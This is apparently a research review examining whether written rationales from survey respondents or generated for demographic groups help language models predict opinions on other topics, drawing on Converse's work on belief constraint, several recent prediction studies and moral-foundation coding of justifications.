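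The generator in PB&J was given all eight seed answers and could look for a reason that fitted several of them. This one was given only one answer and the demographics, both of which the predictor already had, so a generated explanation could at best add what people with that background and that answer tend to say. Any advantage of the respondents' own explanations roughly measures what they wrote that a model could not infer. It probably underestimates this, because the generator had learned from the most helpful examples, while the respondents' own explanations included careless ones.

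### Accuracy within and across topics

The researchers ran two tests. In the all-topics test, the seed answers were the nine that respondents had explained, and the predictor forecast the other 21. In the cross-topic test, the seed answers were the ten on food and medicine, three of them with explanations, and the predictor forecast the 20 answers on inequality and the future. Both tests added the explanations to the demographics and seed answers, so neither measured how well explanations predict on their own. The predictors were GPT-4o and Mistral 7B, neither trained for the task. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts.

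| Predictor reads | All topics, GPT-4o | All topics, Mistral | Cross-topic, GPT-4o | Cross-topic, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 42.4 | 42.4 | 39.2 | 39.7 |
| Demographics and seed answers | 45.2 | 44.4 | 39.8 | 40.1 |
| The same, with generated explanations | 46.3 | 45.1 | 40.0 | 40.4 |
| The same, with own explanations | 48.1 | 46.2 | 40.2 | 40.4 |
| The same, with worldview | 46.2 | 41.9 | 40.4 | 41.0 |
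| The same, with worldview and own explanations | 48.3 | 45.4 | 40.7 | 40.8 |

In the all-topics test, respondents' own explanations raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 3.0 points, or about 270 more correct forecasts out of 9,000. Generated explanations raised it by 1.2 points. The researchers compared each gain with the baseline but did not test the difference between them. However, they treat the 1.2-point gain as real, so the larger 1.8-point gap between the two is probably not due to chance either. With Mistral, only respondents' own explanations made a significant difference.

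The advantage nearly disappeared in the cross-topic test. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 39.8% to 40.2% with respondents' own explanations and to 40.0% with generated ones. Neither change was significant, and the difference between the two kinds of explanation was about 16 forecasts out of 8,600. Random guessing among the listed options would be right about 32% of the time, so the higher figure is only about 8 points above chance.

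The cross-topic test is harder because the explanation has to contain something general. One respondent preferred organic food after reading about the dangers of pesticides. In the all-topics test, that reason almost directly suggests an answer to the held-out question of whether food additives pose a serious health risk. It has no obvious bearing on whether breaking up large corporations would reduce inequality, unless it reflects a wider attitude such as distrust of big business. A compressed model of someone's views has to include such attitudes because it stands in for answers on many subjects. An explanation that helps predict only the answers to closely related questions is more like an additional seed answer than a model of this kind.

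The two tests are not fully comparable because the cross-topic predictor had three explanations instead of nine. If the 3.0-point gain were spread evenly over nine explanations, three would add about 1 point. The cross-topic predictor's three added 0.4, so the change of subject probably accounts for only part of the drop. A better design would use three explanations in both tests and change only the subject of the held-out questions.

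Like the explanations, the seed answers failed to carry over to other topics. In the all-topics test, they improved on demographics by 2.8 points with GPT-4o. In the cross-topic test, ten seed answers improved on demographics by 0.6 points. Either people's views on food and medicine have little to do with their views on the economy and the future, or these models could not find the connection.

Worldview helped slightly more than explanations did in predicting answers across topics. It gave Mistral a significant gain of 0.9 points, and GPT-4o made a significant gain of the same size when it had both worldview and explanations. The choice of surveys may partly explain this. Half of the cross-topic questions came from a survey about 2050, and worldview correlated most strongly with answers to that survey. For example, people who see the world as good were more likely to expect children to have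 a better standard of living (a correlation of 0.34). The predictor may have used the worldview scores to identify optimists without learning much about their economic views.

### What a single explanation is worth

To measure the contribution of one explanation $e$, the researchers define its *utility* as the average gain in log-likelihood over the held-out questions:

$$\mathcal M(e) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{j \in T}\big[\ln P(a_j \mid q_j, U, e) - \ln P(a_j \mid q_j, U)\big].$$

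$T$ is the set of held-out questions, $q_j$ is one of them and $a_j$ is the respondent's real answer. $U$ contains the respondent's demographics and the one seed answer that $e$ explains, and $P$ is the probability assigned by Mistral 7B. The quantity is the reduction in log loss from adding the explanation, so it measures usable information for a predictor with no training.

Take the respondent who thought organic food was overpriced to exploit a trend. A predictor might conclude that this person distrusts business. With invented probabilities for the respondent's real answers, the calculation could look like this:

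| Held-out question | Without the explanation | With it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would breaking up large corporations reduce inequality? | 30% | 45% | 0.405 |
| Are food additives a serious risk? | 50% | 55% | 0.095 |
| Does science need government money? | 60% | 40% | −0.405 |

The utility is the average of the last column, 0.032. The explanation changed two forecasts a great deal, but the changes cancel out.

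The real explanations had a mean utility of 0.024, which would raise the probability the predictor gives the true answer from 40% to 41%. The best explanation scored 0.317, enough to raise 40% to 55%, and the worst scored −0.503, which would lower it to 24%. Most scores were close to the mean. The mean is small but consistent with other results. In Sorensen and colleagues' experiment, a full value profile added 0.030 nats beyond political survey respondents' demographics, although that predictor was trained and the questions were different.

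A negative score means the predictor assigned less probability to the respondent's real answers when given the explanation. Even a sincere and sensible explanation can have this effect if the predictor draws a conclusion from it that the respondent would not, as with the science question above.

The researchers compared explanations that had unusually high scores with those that had unusually low scores. The high-scoring explanations were more than twice as long. They were also closer in wording to the question they explained (a similarity of 0.61 against 0.48, where 1 is identical) and slightly closer to the held-out questions and answers (0.18 against 0.15). The researchers suggest that longer explanations may overlap more with the held-out questions. If so, some of their value is leakage, because a respondent who happens to mention a later topic has already partly answered the question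 about it. But the difference in similarity is small, and longer explanations may just contain more reasons.

GPT-4o, used as a judge, found signs of the respondent's worldview more often in the low-scoring explanations than in the high-scoring ones. This is discouraging for predicting answers on other topics, because general remarks about the world should be the most likely to apply to them. But the researchers had not validated the judge, and a stronger predictor than Mistral 7B might have made better use of such remarks.

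The usefulness of explanations also depended on the question. The most useful ones were about how much responsibility churches should have for reducing economic inequality, and the least useful were about whether medical treatments are worth their costs. One person answered "none" to the church question and explained that the job belongs to government, and that very large churches should pay some tax. Someone else could answer "none" because they oppose redistribution of any kind. These two people would probably disagree about government benefits for the poor, so their explanations would help a lot in predicting their answers on that topic. A researcher who can collect only a few explanations should ask about answers that people give for opposite reasons.

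### Converse on how opinions hang together

Weak prediction across topics may have more to do with people than with models. *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964) defined the *constraint* between a person's opinions as how well we could predict the person's other opinions from one we already know. A held-out test measures the same thing, except that the prediction can also draw on a rationale.

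Converse distinguished between knowing "what goes with what" and knowing why. In his example, most Americans had picked up the idea that Communists were atheists, but he doubted that more than a quarter would even try to explain the connection. Someone who knows why several opinions belong together can work out how a person who holds them would answer a new question. A rationale should give the predictor this knowledge, but if the respondent lacks it, the predictor will deduce opinions that the respondent never formed.

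One man in Converse's interviews called himself a strong Socialist because he was a working man and Socialists stood up for working people against the rich. He also felt strongly that government should leave electric power and housing to private business. Almost any predictor given an accurate quotation of his reason for being a Socialist would get his answer about private business wrong.

To see how common this was, Converse compared a 1958 national sample of the public with that year's candidates for Congress. Both groups answered similar questions on domestic issues, such as federal aid to education, and foreign ones, such as economic aid to other countries. The table gives the average strength of the correlations, where 0 means no connection.

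| Correlation between | Candidates | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Two domestic issues | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Two foreign issues | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| A domestic and a foreign issue | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| An issue and party preference | 0.39 | 0.11 |

Among the public, opinions correlated about half as strongly across the two domains as within either one. The candidates' opinions correlated more strongly across domains than the public's did within a single domain.

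Despite these correlations, ordinary people's opinions could still be coherent in ways peculiar to each person. A rationale about one person could then capture a pattern that never shows up in a population. Converse rejected the idea that opinions were coherent in this way because people's answers changed too much. When interviewers asked the same people the same questions about two years apart, only about 13 in 20 took the same side on a typical issue, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance.

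Converse proposed that some people have fixed views on an issue and the rest answer more or less at random. On a question with two sides, we would see 13 in 20 if 30% had fixed views and 70% tossed a coin, since 0.30 + 0.70/2 = 0.65. In that case, even a predictor with a perfect account of every fixed view would be right about only the 30% and about half of the others, so its accuracy could not exceed 65%. Converse's model fitted the issue of private business's role in housing and power almost perfectly. It fitted the other issues less well, perhaps because some people had genuinely changed their minds.

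Converse also found two exceptions. First, opinions were much more closely correlated when the questions concerned a visible social group. Among the public, answers on school desegregation and on fair treatment for Black Americans in jobs and housing had a correlation of 0.57, far higher than any other pair. Second, among people who had real opinions on both of two issues, those opinions were much more closely correlated than in the public as a whole, which closed much of the gap with the candidates. A true rationale could therefore predict well for questions about a visible social group, or for respondents who have real opinions on both issues.

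The order of the questions may have inflated the all-topics results in *PrimeX*. Converse describes an experiment by the psychologist William McGuire in which students answered logically related questions scattered through a long questionnaire, and gave more consistent answers a week later. Just thinking about related ideas seems to make them more consistent. The *PrimeX* respondents explained three answers and then immediately answered seven more questions from the same survey, so their answers within a topic may have been more consistent than usual. Nearly half of them also had at least a bachelor's degree, and Converse would expect educated people's opinions to be more closely connected than most people's.

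### The main replies

The longest-running objection to Converse is that he attributed unstable answers to missing opinions when the fault lay in the questions. A person with a settled view may answer a vague question differently each time. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, argued that averaging the answers to several questions removes much of this error and reveals stable opinions across the public, at least on broad areas of policy.

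Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing “What Goes with What”*, tested that argument on 475 Americans surveyed in both 1972 and 1976. Averaging answers to four economic questions instead of using one raised the correlation between the two years from 0.43 to 0.61, as the argument predicts. The researchers then divided respondents by whether they knew which presidential candidate stood to the left of the other on each issue. The correlation was 0.88 among those who knew this for all four issues and 0.36, even after averaging, among those who knew it for none. Vague questions should have lowered the correlation in both groups. Freeder and colleagues conclude that much of the instability is in the opinions themselves and that only about 20% to 40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues. They don't claim that knowing the candidates' positions causes stability,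 since people who care about an issue may also learn where the candidates stand.

A respondent's answer may vary at random because the question is vague or because the respondent has no settled opinion. A predictor can't foresee either kind of variation, so both put the same low ceiling on accuracy when a test scores one answer at a time. Averaging several answers should raise that ceiling most for people with settled views. *PrimeX* reports accuracy on single answers, so its scores may understate how well the predictors captured some respondents' views.

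The public may also have changed since 1958. In *Partisans without Constraint*, Baldassarri and Gelman (2008) found in surveys from 1972 to 2004 that people's positions on issues had become more closely tied to their party, but they found little evidence that pairs of issues had become more closely tied to each other. If that pattern has lasted, a rationale that reveals a respondent's party has become more useful for prediction, while one that explains a single opinion has gained much less. Scores could then rise more because rationales leak the respondent's party than because the reasons are better.

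If one opinion supports another, changing the first should shift the second. Coppock and Green (2022) found no such effect, even in a sample of political elites, whose opinions do correlate. They suggest that elites may align their positions partly because others criticize them for inconsistency. If so, a rationale that derives several opinions from one principle could predict an elite respondent's answers very well and still be wrong about how those opinions came to fit together.

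### What averaging does for a group

Random answers are a much smaller problem in a group, because they tend to cancel out. Suppose that groups differ in some general leaning, that this leaning accounts for 5% of the variation in people's answers on each of two issues, and that everything else is unrelated. Between individuals, the correlation between the two issues is only 0.05. Between the averages of groups with 500 members each, it is

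$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95/500} = 0.96.$$

With 20 members in each group, it is 0.51. A rationale that identifies the leaning could therefore predict a large group's average on the second issue well, even if it barely predicted any one member's answer. The example assumes that the same leaning affects both issues. If a different leaning affects each issue, averaging will show that they are unrelated.

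However, averaging does not remove all the effects of random answers. Suppose that 30% of a group have fixed views on a question, that 80% of these people agree, and that the other 70% answer at random. The share of the whole group that agrees is 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 50% = 59%. A predictor that starts from an even split can lower its log loss by at most 0.016 nats. If everyone had fixed views in the same proportions, the share would be 80% and the possible improvement 0.193 nats, about twelve times as much. Because random answers pull every group's share towards 50%, a good rationale can improve predictions less, and an experiment needs many questions and large groups to detect its effect.

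The rationale in this example would also describe the reasons of only the 24% of the group who have fixed views and agree. The others who agree have no lasting reason for doing so. A text worded as "this group believes" could predict the 59% correctly and still be untrue of most members, including most of those who agree.

The published experiments forecast only individuals, but the *PrimeX* data could support a first test on groups. Each of its four age groups has between 200 and 231 people, so even the smallest could have written up to 1,800 explanations. A generator could summarize a group's explanations on food and medicine, and a predictor could use the summary to forecast the share of the group giving each answer to questions about the economy. With 200 people, the standard error of a share near 50% is about 3.5 percentage points, so only fairly large differences between age groups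 would be usable.

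## Rationales written for demographic groups

Some researchers ask a model for the reasons of a whole group, such as liberals or people over 65. In *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment*, Yunfan Zhang, Kathleen McKeown and Smaranda Muresan (2025) gave models a question from OpinionQA and the name of a group. The models wrote a paragraph of reasoning from the group's point of view, then predicted the group's most common answer.

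### Checking the reasoning against the same question

The researchers trained several versions of two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. One version learned to give the group's most common answer without reasoning. Another learned from explanations by GPT-4.1 Mini. When GPT-4.1 Mini predicted the group's answer correctly, the researchers kept its reasoning. When it was wrong, they gave it the right answer and prompted it to explain why that answer was the most popular, stating the conclusion only at the end of the explanation.

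Another version of the model was trained with reinforcement learning. It generated 16 attempts at each question, and training raised the probability of attempts that ended in the right answer. The reward did not depend on the reasoning.

They tested the models on about 9,000 pairs of a group and a question, using questions that were not in the training data. To see whether the reasoning supported the answer, they gave 1,000 of the texts to a judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which saw the question and its options and picked the option that best fitted the text.

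| How the model learned | Accuracy, Llama | Accuracy, Qwen | Judge agrees with Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training, reasons first | 53.5% | 55.7% | 79.1% |
| Trained on answers alone | 67.7% | 69.4% | – |
| Trained on GPT-4.1 Mini's explanations | 65.8% | 66.1% | 94.6% |
| Rewarded for correct answers | 72.3% | 70.2% | 70.3% |

The score in the last column shows whether the text fits the answer Llama gave with it. The judge answered the same question that the text was about, and its answer counted as a match if it agreed with Llama's, even when the group had chosen something else. The score therefore doesn't show whether the text would help anyone predict the group's other answers.

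The models also wrote these texts without access to the group's answer, except that GPT-4.1 Mini had it for the training examples it had first got wrong.

A text can score well with the judge simply by ending with its conclusion, as GPT-4.1 Mini was instructed to do. Hase and colleagues found the same kind of leakage in explanations of a model's own answers. Training on GPT-4.1 Mini's texts gave Llama its highest agreement with the judge but made it less accurate than the version that wrote no reasons. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the final answer had little weight in training because the explanations were so long. Another possibility is that explanations written to fit a known answer mostly teach a model to justify answers rather than predict them.

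Rewarded reasoning, by contrast, had the highest accuracy and the lowest agreement. The researchers attribute this to the reward encouraging a model to consider several points of view, which makes its conclusion harder to see. They looked for evidence in a second dataset, ValuePrism, where Sorensen and colleagues collected moral judgements about whether a value such as "autonomy" supports an action, opposes it or does neither. Where the judge and Llama disagreed, 58.6% of the predictions were "neither", compared with 15.9% of the correct answers in the data. They also read 20 of these texts and found more than one point of view in each.

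This explanation is only partly convincing. On the moral judgements, Llama's agreement with the judge was 77.1% before the training and 77.3% after it, so the reward did not make the conclusions harder to see. One published example also concerns diverting a trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. Llama's text concludes that autonomy "supports the situation, but with some reservations", but Llama then answers "oppose". That answer counts as correct, so a reader who trusted the text would have got it wrong.

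The published figures also don't show how often the texts point to the group's real answer. With rewarded reasoning, Llama was right 72.3% of the time, and the judge disagreed with it 29.7% of the time. If all the disagreements were about answers Llama had right, the judge was right only 42.6% of the time. If they included all of Llama's mistakes and the judge corrected every one, it was right 98.0% of the time. GPT-4.1, which had no extra training, was right 66.3% of the time, and the judge agreed with it 95.7% of the time, so the same calculation gives a narrower range of 62% to 71%. Both ranges assume that the 1,000 texts were typical. Scoring the judge's existing answers against the survey would show how often it was right.

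Even then, the target would be one answer per group, which Sorensen and colleagues describe as treating disagreement within a group as noise.

### Rewarding correct answers about political parties

Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues (2026) used a similar reward in *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs*. Most of their targets were individual Swiss candidates and American survey respondents, but six were German political parties. A party suits this kind of test because it has one official position on each issue, so the model doesn't have to predict disagreement within the group.

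The researchers trained a separate model for each party on between 646 and 760 of the party's answers to the Wahl-O-Mat, an online questionnaire that matches voters with parties. They then tested each model on 30 statements from a different questionnaire. The prompt described the model only as a German voter, so the party's outlook had to come from the training.

The model learned first from examples of reasoning followed by an answer, then from a reward for correct answers, the right format and a set length. German parties publish a comment explaining each of their Wahl-O-Mat answers. Berdoz and colleagues describe making up arguments only for the Swiss and American data, so the German models presumably learned from the parties' own comments. If so, this is a rare case of a model learning from a group's own stated reasons.

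| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Magistral 24B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 68.3% | 61.7% | 72.6% |
| Reward only | 60.6% | 53.2% | 72.1% |
| Examples, then reward | 75.1% | 71.2% | 75.1% |

A baseline that gives a party's most common training answer to every test statement would be right about 61% of the time, according to the published answer shares. (The paper's accuracy table lists 27.44% for this baseline, but that figure comes from another table, which uses a different measure.) The best models were therefore only about 14 points more accurate than the baseline, and two of the three models trained with the reward alone were no more accurate than it.

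Adding the reward to the examples raised accuracy by 2.5 to 9.4 points, but only Qwen's gain was still significant after Berdoz and colleagues corrected for the number of tests. The tests compared repeated runs on the same 180 answers, 30 for each of six parties, so they don't account for how the result might differ with another 30 statements.

The models trained only on examples also wrote reasons before answering. The comparison therefore measures what the reward added to models that were already reasoning, although the title presents the result as an effect of reasoning.

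Some of the reasons would also be of little use to anyone else. One model produced an answer in favour of legalising same-sex marriage, with a rationale that included the need to protect neighbourhoods from street prostitution. Another, trained on a left-wing Swiss politician, produced an argument against new nuclear power stations because they might contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers consider it unlikely that anyone would make that argument in this context. A second predictor who read these texts might draw odd conclusions about the party's or the politician's other views.

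### Adding reasoning without extra training

Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, compared eight ways of getting survey answers from models that had no extra training for the task. They described individual respondents to the models, collected the answers, and added them up to get the share giving each answer in groups such as women or the residents of one state. They used three surveys on how people had voted in the 2016 US election and the 2017 and 2025 German elections, and seven questions about social and cultural change from a Pew survey.

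In the three methods that matter most here, the model names an option straight away, writes its reasoning and then names an option, or gives a probability for every option. The table shows how each method's error for groups differs from the error of a common method, which uses the probabilities of the first word the model would write. Lower figures are better. For votes, the error is the *total variation distance*, the share of simulated votes that would have to change to match the real result. For the Pew questions, it is the Wasserstein distance.

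| Survey | Option only | Reasoning, then option | Probability for every option |
|---|---|---|---|
| US 2016 | +0.045 | +0.061 | −0.028 |
| Germany 2017 | −0.165 | −0.197 | −0.219 |
| Germany 2025 | −0.287 | −0.312 | −0.296 |
| Pew 2021 | +0.012 | −0.010 | −0.016 |

Models that reasoned before choosing an option did better on three of the four surveys than those that chose straight away. In the German elections, reasoning brought the simulated shares about 3 percentage points closer to the real ones. But forecasts of individual votes were slightly worse with reasoning in all three elections. Perhaps reasoning makes the answers more varied, which would improve estimates of a group's shares but get more individuals wrong. The differences are small, and the significance tests compared each method with the common baseline rather than with the other methods.

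On three surveys, asking for probabilities worked better than reasoning. Log loss also requires probabilities, so a predictor reading a group's rationale should probably give them.

Ahnert and colleagues base their main conclusion about reasoning on a separate comparison. They ran Qwen 3 8B and Qwen 3 32B with and without the long passage of reasoning that these models can produce before they reply. The reasoning did not consistently improve the forecasts for groups, and it sometimes made them worse. This evidence covers only two models and their default style of reasoning. In the researchers' example of a decline, the method already made the model write a reason as part of its reply, so the comparison was between some reasoning and more of it.

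### Reasoning about who will be offended

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, report a better result for reasoning. They predicted which texts people from different backgrounds would find offensive, using three datasets in which many people rated each text. One was DICES, which Sorensen and colleagues also used.

The model first estimated how a broad population would react to the text. It then predicted whether a particular rater would be more offended than that population, less offended or neither, and finally whether the rater would call the text offensive. In one version, the model was given no information about the rater. In the second, it was given the rater's demographic details. In the third, it was given the same details and also wrote a passage about how someone with those details might read the text. The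 model reasoned about the text itself in all three versions, so comparing the last two measures only the effect of reasoning about the rater.

The researchers measured each group's general tendency by averaging how far its ratings were above or below everyone's ratings of the same texts, then compared this with the average difference the model had predicted. The version that reasoned about the rater matched the real tendencies better than the version that only had the demographic details, which predicted no difference in the vast majority of cases.

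A general tendency is a single number for each group, though. A model could get it right by assuming that one group is always slightly more easily offended than another, without knowing what offends either of them. A rationale that predicts held-out answers has to capture more than a general tendency, because the size and direction of the difference between the group's views and the public's vary from question to question.

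Japanese raters in the study were less likely than others to call texts offensive, but the model correctly predicted that one of them would be more offended than most people by a text on a historically sensitive subject. To see how often models predict such exceptions correctly, Wang and colleagues subtracted each group's general tendency and checked whether the model predicted the direction of the remaining difference. Only the untrained models did significantly better than chance, by less than 4 percentage points.

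Reasoning about the rater did not improve forecasts of how a group would judge a particular text either. In the untrained models, demographic details reduced the average squared error from 0.263 to 0.230, and with reasoning the error was 0.235. In the trained models, demographic details reduced it from 0.198 to 0.179, and with reasoning it was 0.181. But for forecasts of the whole population's judgments, reasoning reduced the trained models' error from 0.095 to 0.075.

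The researchers also replaced the model's predictions about the rater with predictions from another text chosen at random. The original predictions did not consistently lead to better final answers than the random ones. Demographics may have been too weakly related to the ratings for the predictions to help, since no single demographic characteristic explained more than 6.2% of the variation in people's ratings of the same text. Reasoning could help more with political opinions, which depend much more on ideology and party.

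### How far the results conflict

The four studies predicted different things and, more importantly, changed different things between one condition and the next.

| Study | Prediction | What the researchers changed | Result for groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | A group's most common answer | Rewarded reasoning instead of training on answers alone | 4.6 points better with Llama, 0.8 with Qwen |
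| Berdoz and colleagues | A party's position | Added a reward to training on examples with reasons | 2.5 to 9.4 points better, one of three gains significant |
| Ahnert and colleagues | Shares of votes and answers | Turned on the model's long reasoning, with no training | No consistent improvement |
| Wang and colleagues | Whether a text is offensive | Added reasoning about the rater | Better on general tendencies, no better on particular texts |

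Accuracy clearly improved only in the two studies that changed the training. Zhang and colleagues did not test a version trained with the reward but without written reasons, so their gain could come from the reward, the reasoning or both. When researchers changed only the reasoning, the effects on groups were small and mixed. The results therefore conflict less than the papers' conclusions do, since all of them are consistent with training on correct answers helping a good deal and writing reasons, by itself, helping little.

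A clear gain from reasoning would still not show that the written reasons predict anything. In all four studies, the model that wrote the reasons also gave the answer, and it still had the group's name, the person's details or a party's positions learned in training when it answered. It could use that information regardless of what it had written, as Llama apparently did in the trolley example. A second predictor that sees only the rationale can't use that information, so the rationale-only test is harder to pass, and passing it would be better evidence that the written reasons are predictive.

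Writing reasons first can also make a model too confident. *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models* (2026) studied models trained to predict shoppers' decisions. In one set of 2,000 decisions about coupons, after the model wrote a few sentences of reasoning, 87% of its probabilities were below 2% or above 98%, and the reasoning added almost no information to the forecast made without it. The reasoning tended to give a sensible-sounding account of the decision rather than the pattern the model had learned from real purchases. Forecasts this extreme would be far off for a group that splits 70 to 30.

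### From survey beliefs to false news

Borah, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *BeliefSim*, tested whether a group's beliefs help predict answers to a very different kind of question. They took US respondents' answers to 126 World Values Survey questions on topics such as religion, trust in science and corruption. They then found the most common answer to each question in each of eight broad groups, such as women, people over 60 or people in rural areas. Models read some of a group's most common answers and predicted whether a member of that group would believe a news claim.

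The answers describe a group but contain no reasons, so they are not a rationale. The researchers also ran a version without the group's name. This version is close to the rationale-only condition, with a list of answers instead of the text and held-out questions on another subject.

The researchers sorted the survey questions into seven kinds, including moral values, trust in sources of knowledge and emotional outlook. On PANDORA, a small set of judgements about rumours, accuracy rose from 56.8% with no information about the person to 65.6% with the group's name and its most useful kind of belief. On MIST, a larger set of true and false headlines, accuracy rose from 88.9% to 90.9%. The group's name contributed only 0.2 to 1.2 points of these gains, and the model's forecasts were worse with the name alone than with no information.

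Using one kind of belief worked better than using all seven. Emotional outlook and moral values were the most useful, although the best choice varied between groups. The group's most common answers were also more useful than two of the same person's judgements about other claims. These results suggest that a short, relevant description of a group can help predict answers to a new type of question.

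The gains are probably overstated. Borah and colleagues picked the best of the seven kinds of belief by its accuracy on the same data. PANDORA provided only 318 examples, so a few of the 8.8 points gained on PANDORA could come from this choice. The MIST figures are also hard to reconcile with the accuracies listed for the seven individual models, which range from 59% to 96% and average about 81%. The researchers say they screened out some outlying runs, which may explain part of the difference.

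A bigger problem is that the groups' beliefs may have been nearly identical. Men and women, for example, probably have the same most common answer to many of the 126 questions. The model may then have benefited from learning what Americans in general believe, rather than anything specific to the group. The researchers could have checked this simply by giving the model the opposite group's answers, but their swaps changed only the group's name and kept the beliefs the same. They also tried including the full range of each group's answers, which would have shown smaller differences, but the results were not stable across models.

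In a second experiment, part of a model learned to predict how each group answered the World Values Survey. Another part then learned to predict belief in news claims, using what the first part had learned. On a later MIST study with new participants, Qwen 2.5 14B reached 92.4% accuracy, compared with 72.0% when trained on news claims alone. Llama and Mistral models improved by 20 points or more. These are large gains from survey data that contain no news claims. However, the test may have reused claims from the training data, in which case it shows transfer to new people more than to new questions. The beliefs are also stored as numbers inside the model, so there is no text for a person to read or for another predictor to use.

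### The missing test

No published study appears to give a predictor only a group's rationale and then score the predictor on questions the rationale wasn't written for. A few come close. *Beyond Static Snapshots* (2026) scores forecasts for demographic groups in China and the United States, including on 31 and 42 survey questions new to the model, but it identifies the groups by demographic details. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) uses written descriptions of people's values to simulate the answers of different countries. The value descriptions gave more accurate results than demographic descriptions or raw example answers, and adding the person's nationality made only a modest difference. But they describe individuals with various values and don't explain why a country's people hold a particular opinion.

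The design of Zhang and colleagues needs only two changes to run the test. The judge should answer a different question from the one the explanation was written for, and its answer should count as correct if it matches the group's survey answer. The prompt that gave GPT-4.1 Mini the group's most popular answer and asked for an explanation can be reused. OpinionQA already contains the groups' answers to the other questions, and nobody would have to train a model or collect new data.

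In one published text, Llama writes as a liberal that the government has a responsibility to make sure everyone has the resources they need, and it correctly predicts that liberals want more assistance for people in need. In the new test, the judge would read this text and then predict what liberals think about another issue, such as taxes on large companies or the use of personal data. The text is clearly relevant to taxes but barely relevant to personal data, so the researcher should group the results by how closely the new question is related to the original one.

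A few changes would make the result much easier to interpret. The text begins "As a liberal", so the researcher would have to delete such phrases to hide the group's name. Besides the usual comparison with no text, the judge should answer every question after seeing only the seed question and its answer. The prompt requires the generated text to end with the group's answer, so the judge could be relying on that answer rather than the reasons. If the judge does equally well with the answer alone, the reasons haven't improved its predictions.

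The judge should also give a probability for every option. A group's most common answer often matches the public's, so a judge that picks only one option could often be right without any rationale. For the same reason, the 500 OpinionQA questions on which groups often disagree would suit the test best.

With 1,000 rationales and ten held-out questions for each, the main condition would require 10,000 short replies from the judge. A rationale based on one seed answer may contain too little information to predict much, so a weak result would not rule out that rationales based on ten or twenty answers could predict better.

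## Coding generated and human justifications by moral foundation

A rationale can predict a group's answers well but give reasons that the group's members wouldn't recognise as their own. To detect this, the companion test compares the kinds of reasons in generated rationales with those in members' own explanations.

To count reasons, researchers need categories, and many take them from moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed in 2004. According to this theory, people judge right and wrong through a few quick, partly innate intuitions that each culture develops in its own way (Zangari, Greco and colleagues, *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models*, 2024). The table lists the five original foundations, each with an invented reason for or against selling meat grown in a laboratory.

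| Foundation | Concern | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Suffering and protection | "No animal has to die for it" |
| Fairness | Cheating and just treatment | "Farmers follow strict rules, so these companies should too" |
| Loyalty | Standing by one's group | "It would betray the farming families round here" |
| Authority | Respect for rules, rank and tradition | "The food agency has approved it" |
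| Sanctity | Purity and disgust | "Meat from a tank is unnatural" |

Some versions add liberty, which would cover "Nobody should tell me what to eat". Jesse Graham, Haidt and Brian Nosek reported in 2009 that American liberals rely mostly on care and fairness, while conservatives draw on all five foundations more evenly. Researchers use the scheme to compare political groups mainly because of this finding.

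### From explanations to a score

The test has five steps.

1. Members of the group answer a question and explain their answer in their own words.
2. The generator writes rationales for the same question. It should write many of them, so that they can vary as members' explanations do. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, prompt a model once for every human judgement they have.
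3. The researcher mixes the two sets of texts and removes whatever shows where each one came from.
4. Coders assign each text to a foundation, or to "none" if it contains no moral reason. Someone who rejects laboratory meat because it costs too much belongs under "none".
5. The researcher compares the share of texts in each category.

Collecting human justifications is harder than it used to be, because some people paste in a chatbot's answer. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same short survey on two recruitment websites and looked for signs of AI use, such as repeated copying and pasting. They flagged 84% of participants on Mechanical Turk and 8% on Prolific. They detected no AI use among 50 Prolific participants whom they had asked not to use it. A researcher who collected justifications on Mechanical Turk would mostly be comparing one model's text with another's.

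It is also difficult to hide from coders whether a person or a model wrote a text. Two raters in the same study judged which answers a model had written, and 80% of the participants they suspected had also shown the telltale behaviour. A coder who can guess the source may read moral language into one set more readily than the other. To reduce this risk, one person can list only the reasons in each text and another can code the lists.

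Suppose the coders produce these shares for a group:

| Foundation | Members | Model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 40% | 20% | 20 |
| Fairness | 25% | 10% | 15 |
| Loyalty | 10% | 15% | 5 |
| Authority | 15% | 30% | 15 |
| Sanctity | 10% | 25% | 15 |

The total variation distance, which Ahnert and colleagues used for simulated votes, is half the sum of the differences:

$$\text{TV} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_f \big|P_{\text{members}}(f) - P_{\text{model}}(f)\big| = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.20 + 0.15 + 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.15) = 0.35.$$

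For the model's category shares to match the human ones, 35% of its texts would have to move to another category. Its justifications for the group appeal to authority and sanctity far too often.

The distance is never quite zero in practice. Two random samples of 100 explanations from these same members would differ by about 0.11 on average, and two samples of 1,000 by about 0.03. To set a standard for a good match, a researcher can randomly split the members' explanations in half and measure the distance between the halves.

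Coding errors have the opposite effect, making a model look closer to the members than it is. If coders choose the right foundation 70% of the time and otherwise pick one of the other four at random, the measured distance in the example drops from 0.35 to 0.22.

As with survey answers, the overall shares can match even if the model has swapped the reasons of members who would eat laboratory meat with those of members who wouldn't. It is safer to compare the reasons separately for each answer. Even then, one foundation can support opposite views. Care for animals favours laboratory meat, but care for the children who would eat it may count against it. Recent versions of the theory split fairness into equality and proportionality, as Yu, Yi and colleagues note in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026). Two groups could mention fairness equally often and disagree about nearly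 every question on welfare, because one means equal shares and the other means that people should get what they have earned.

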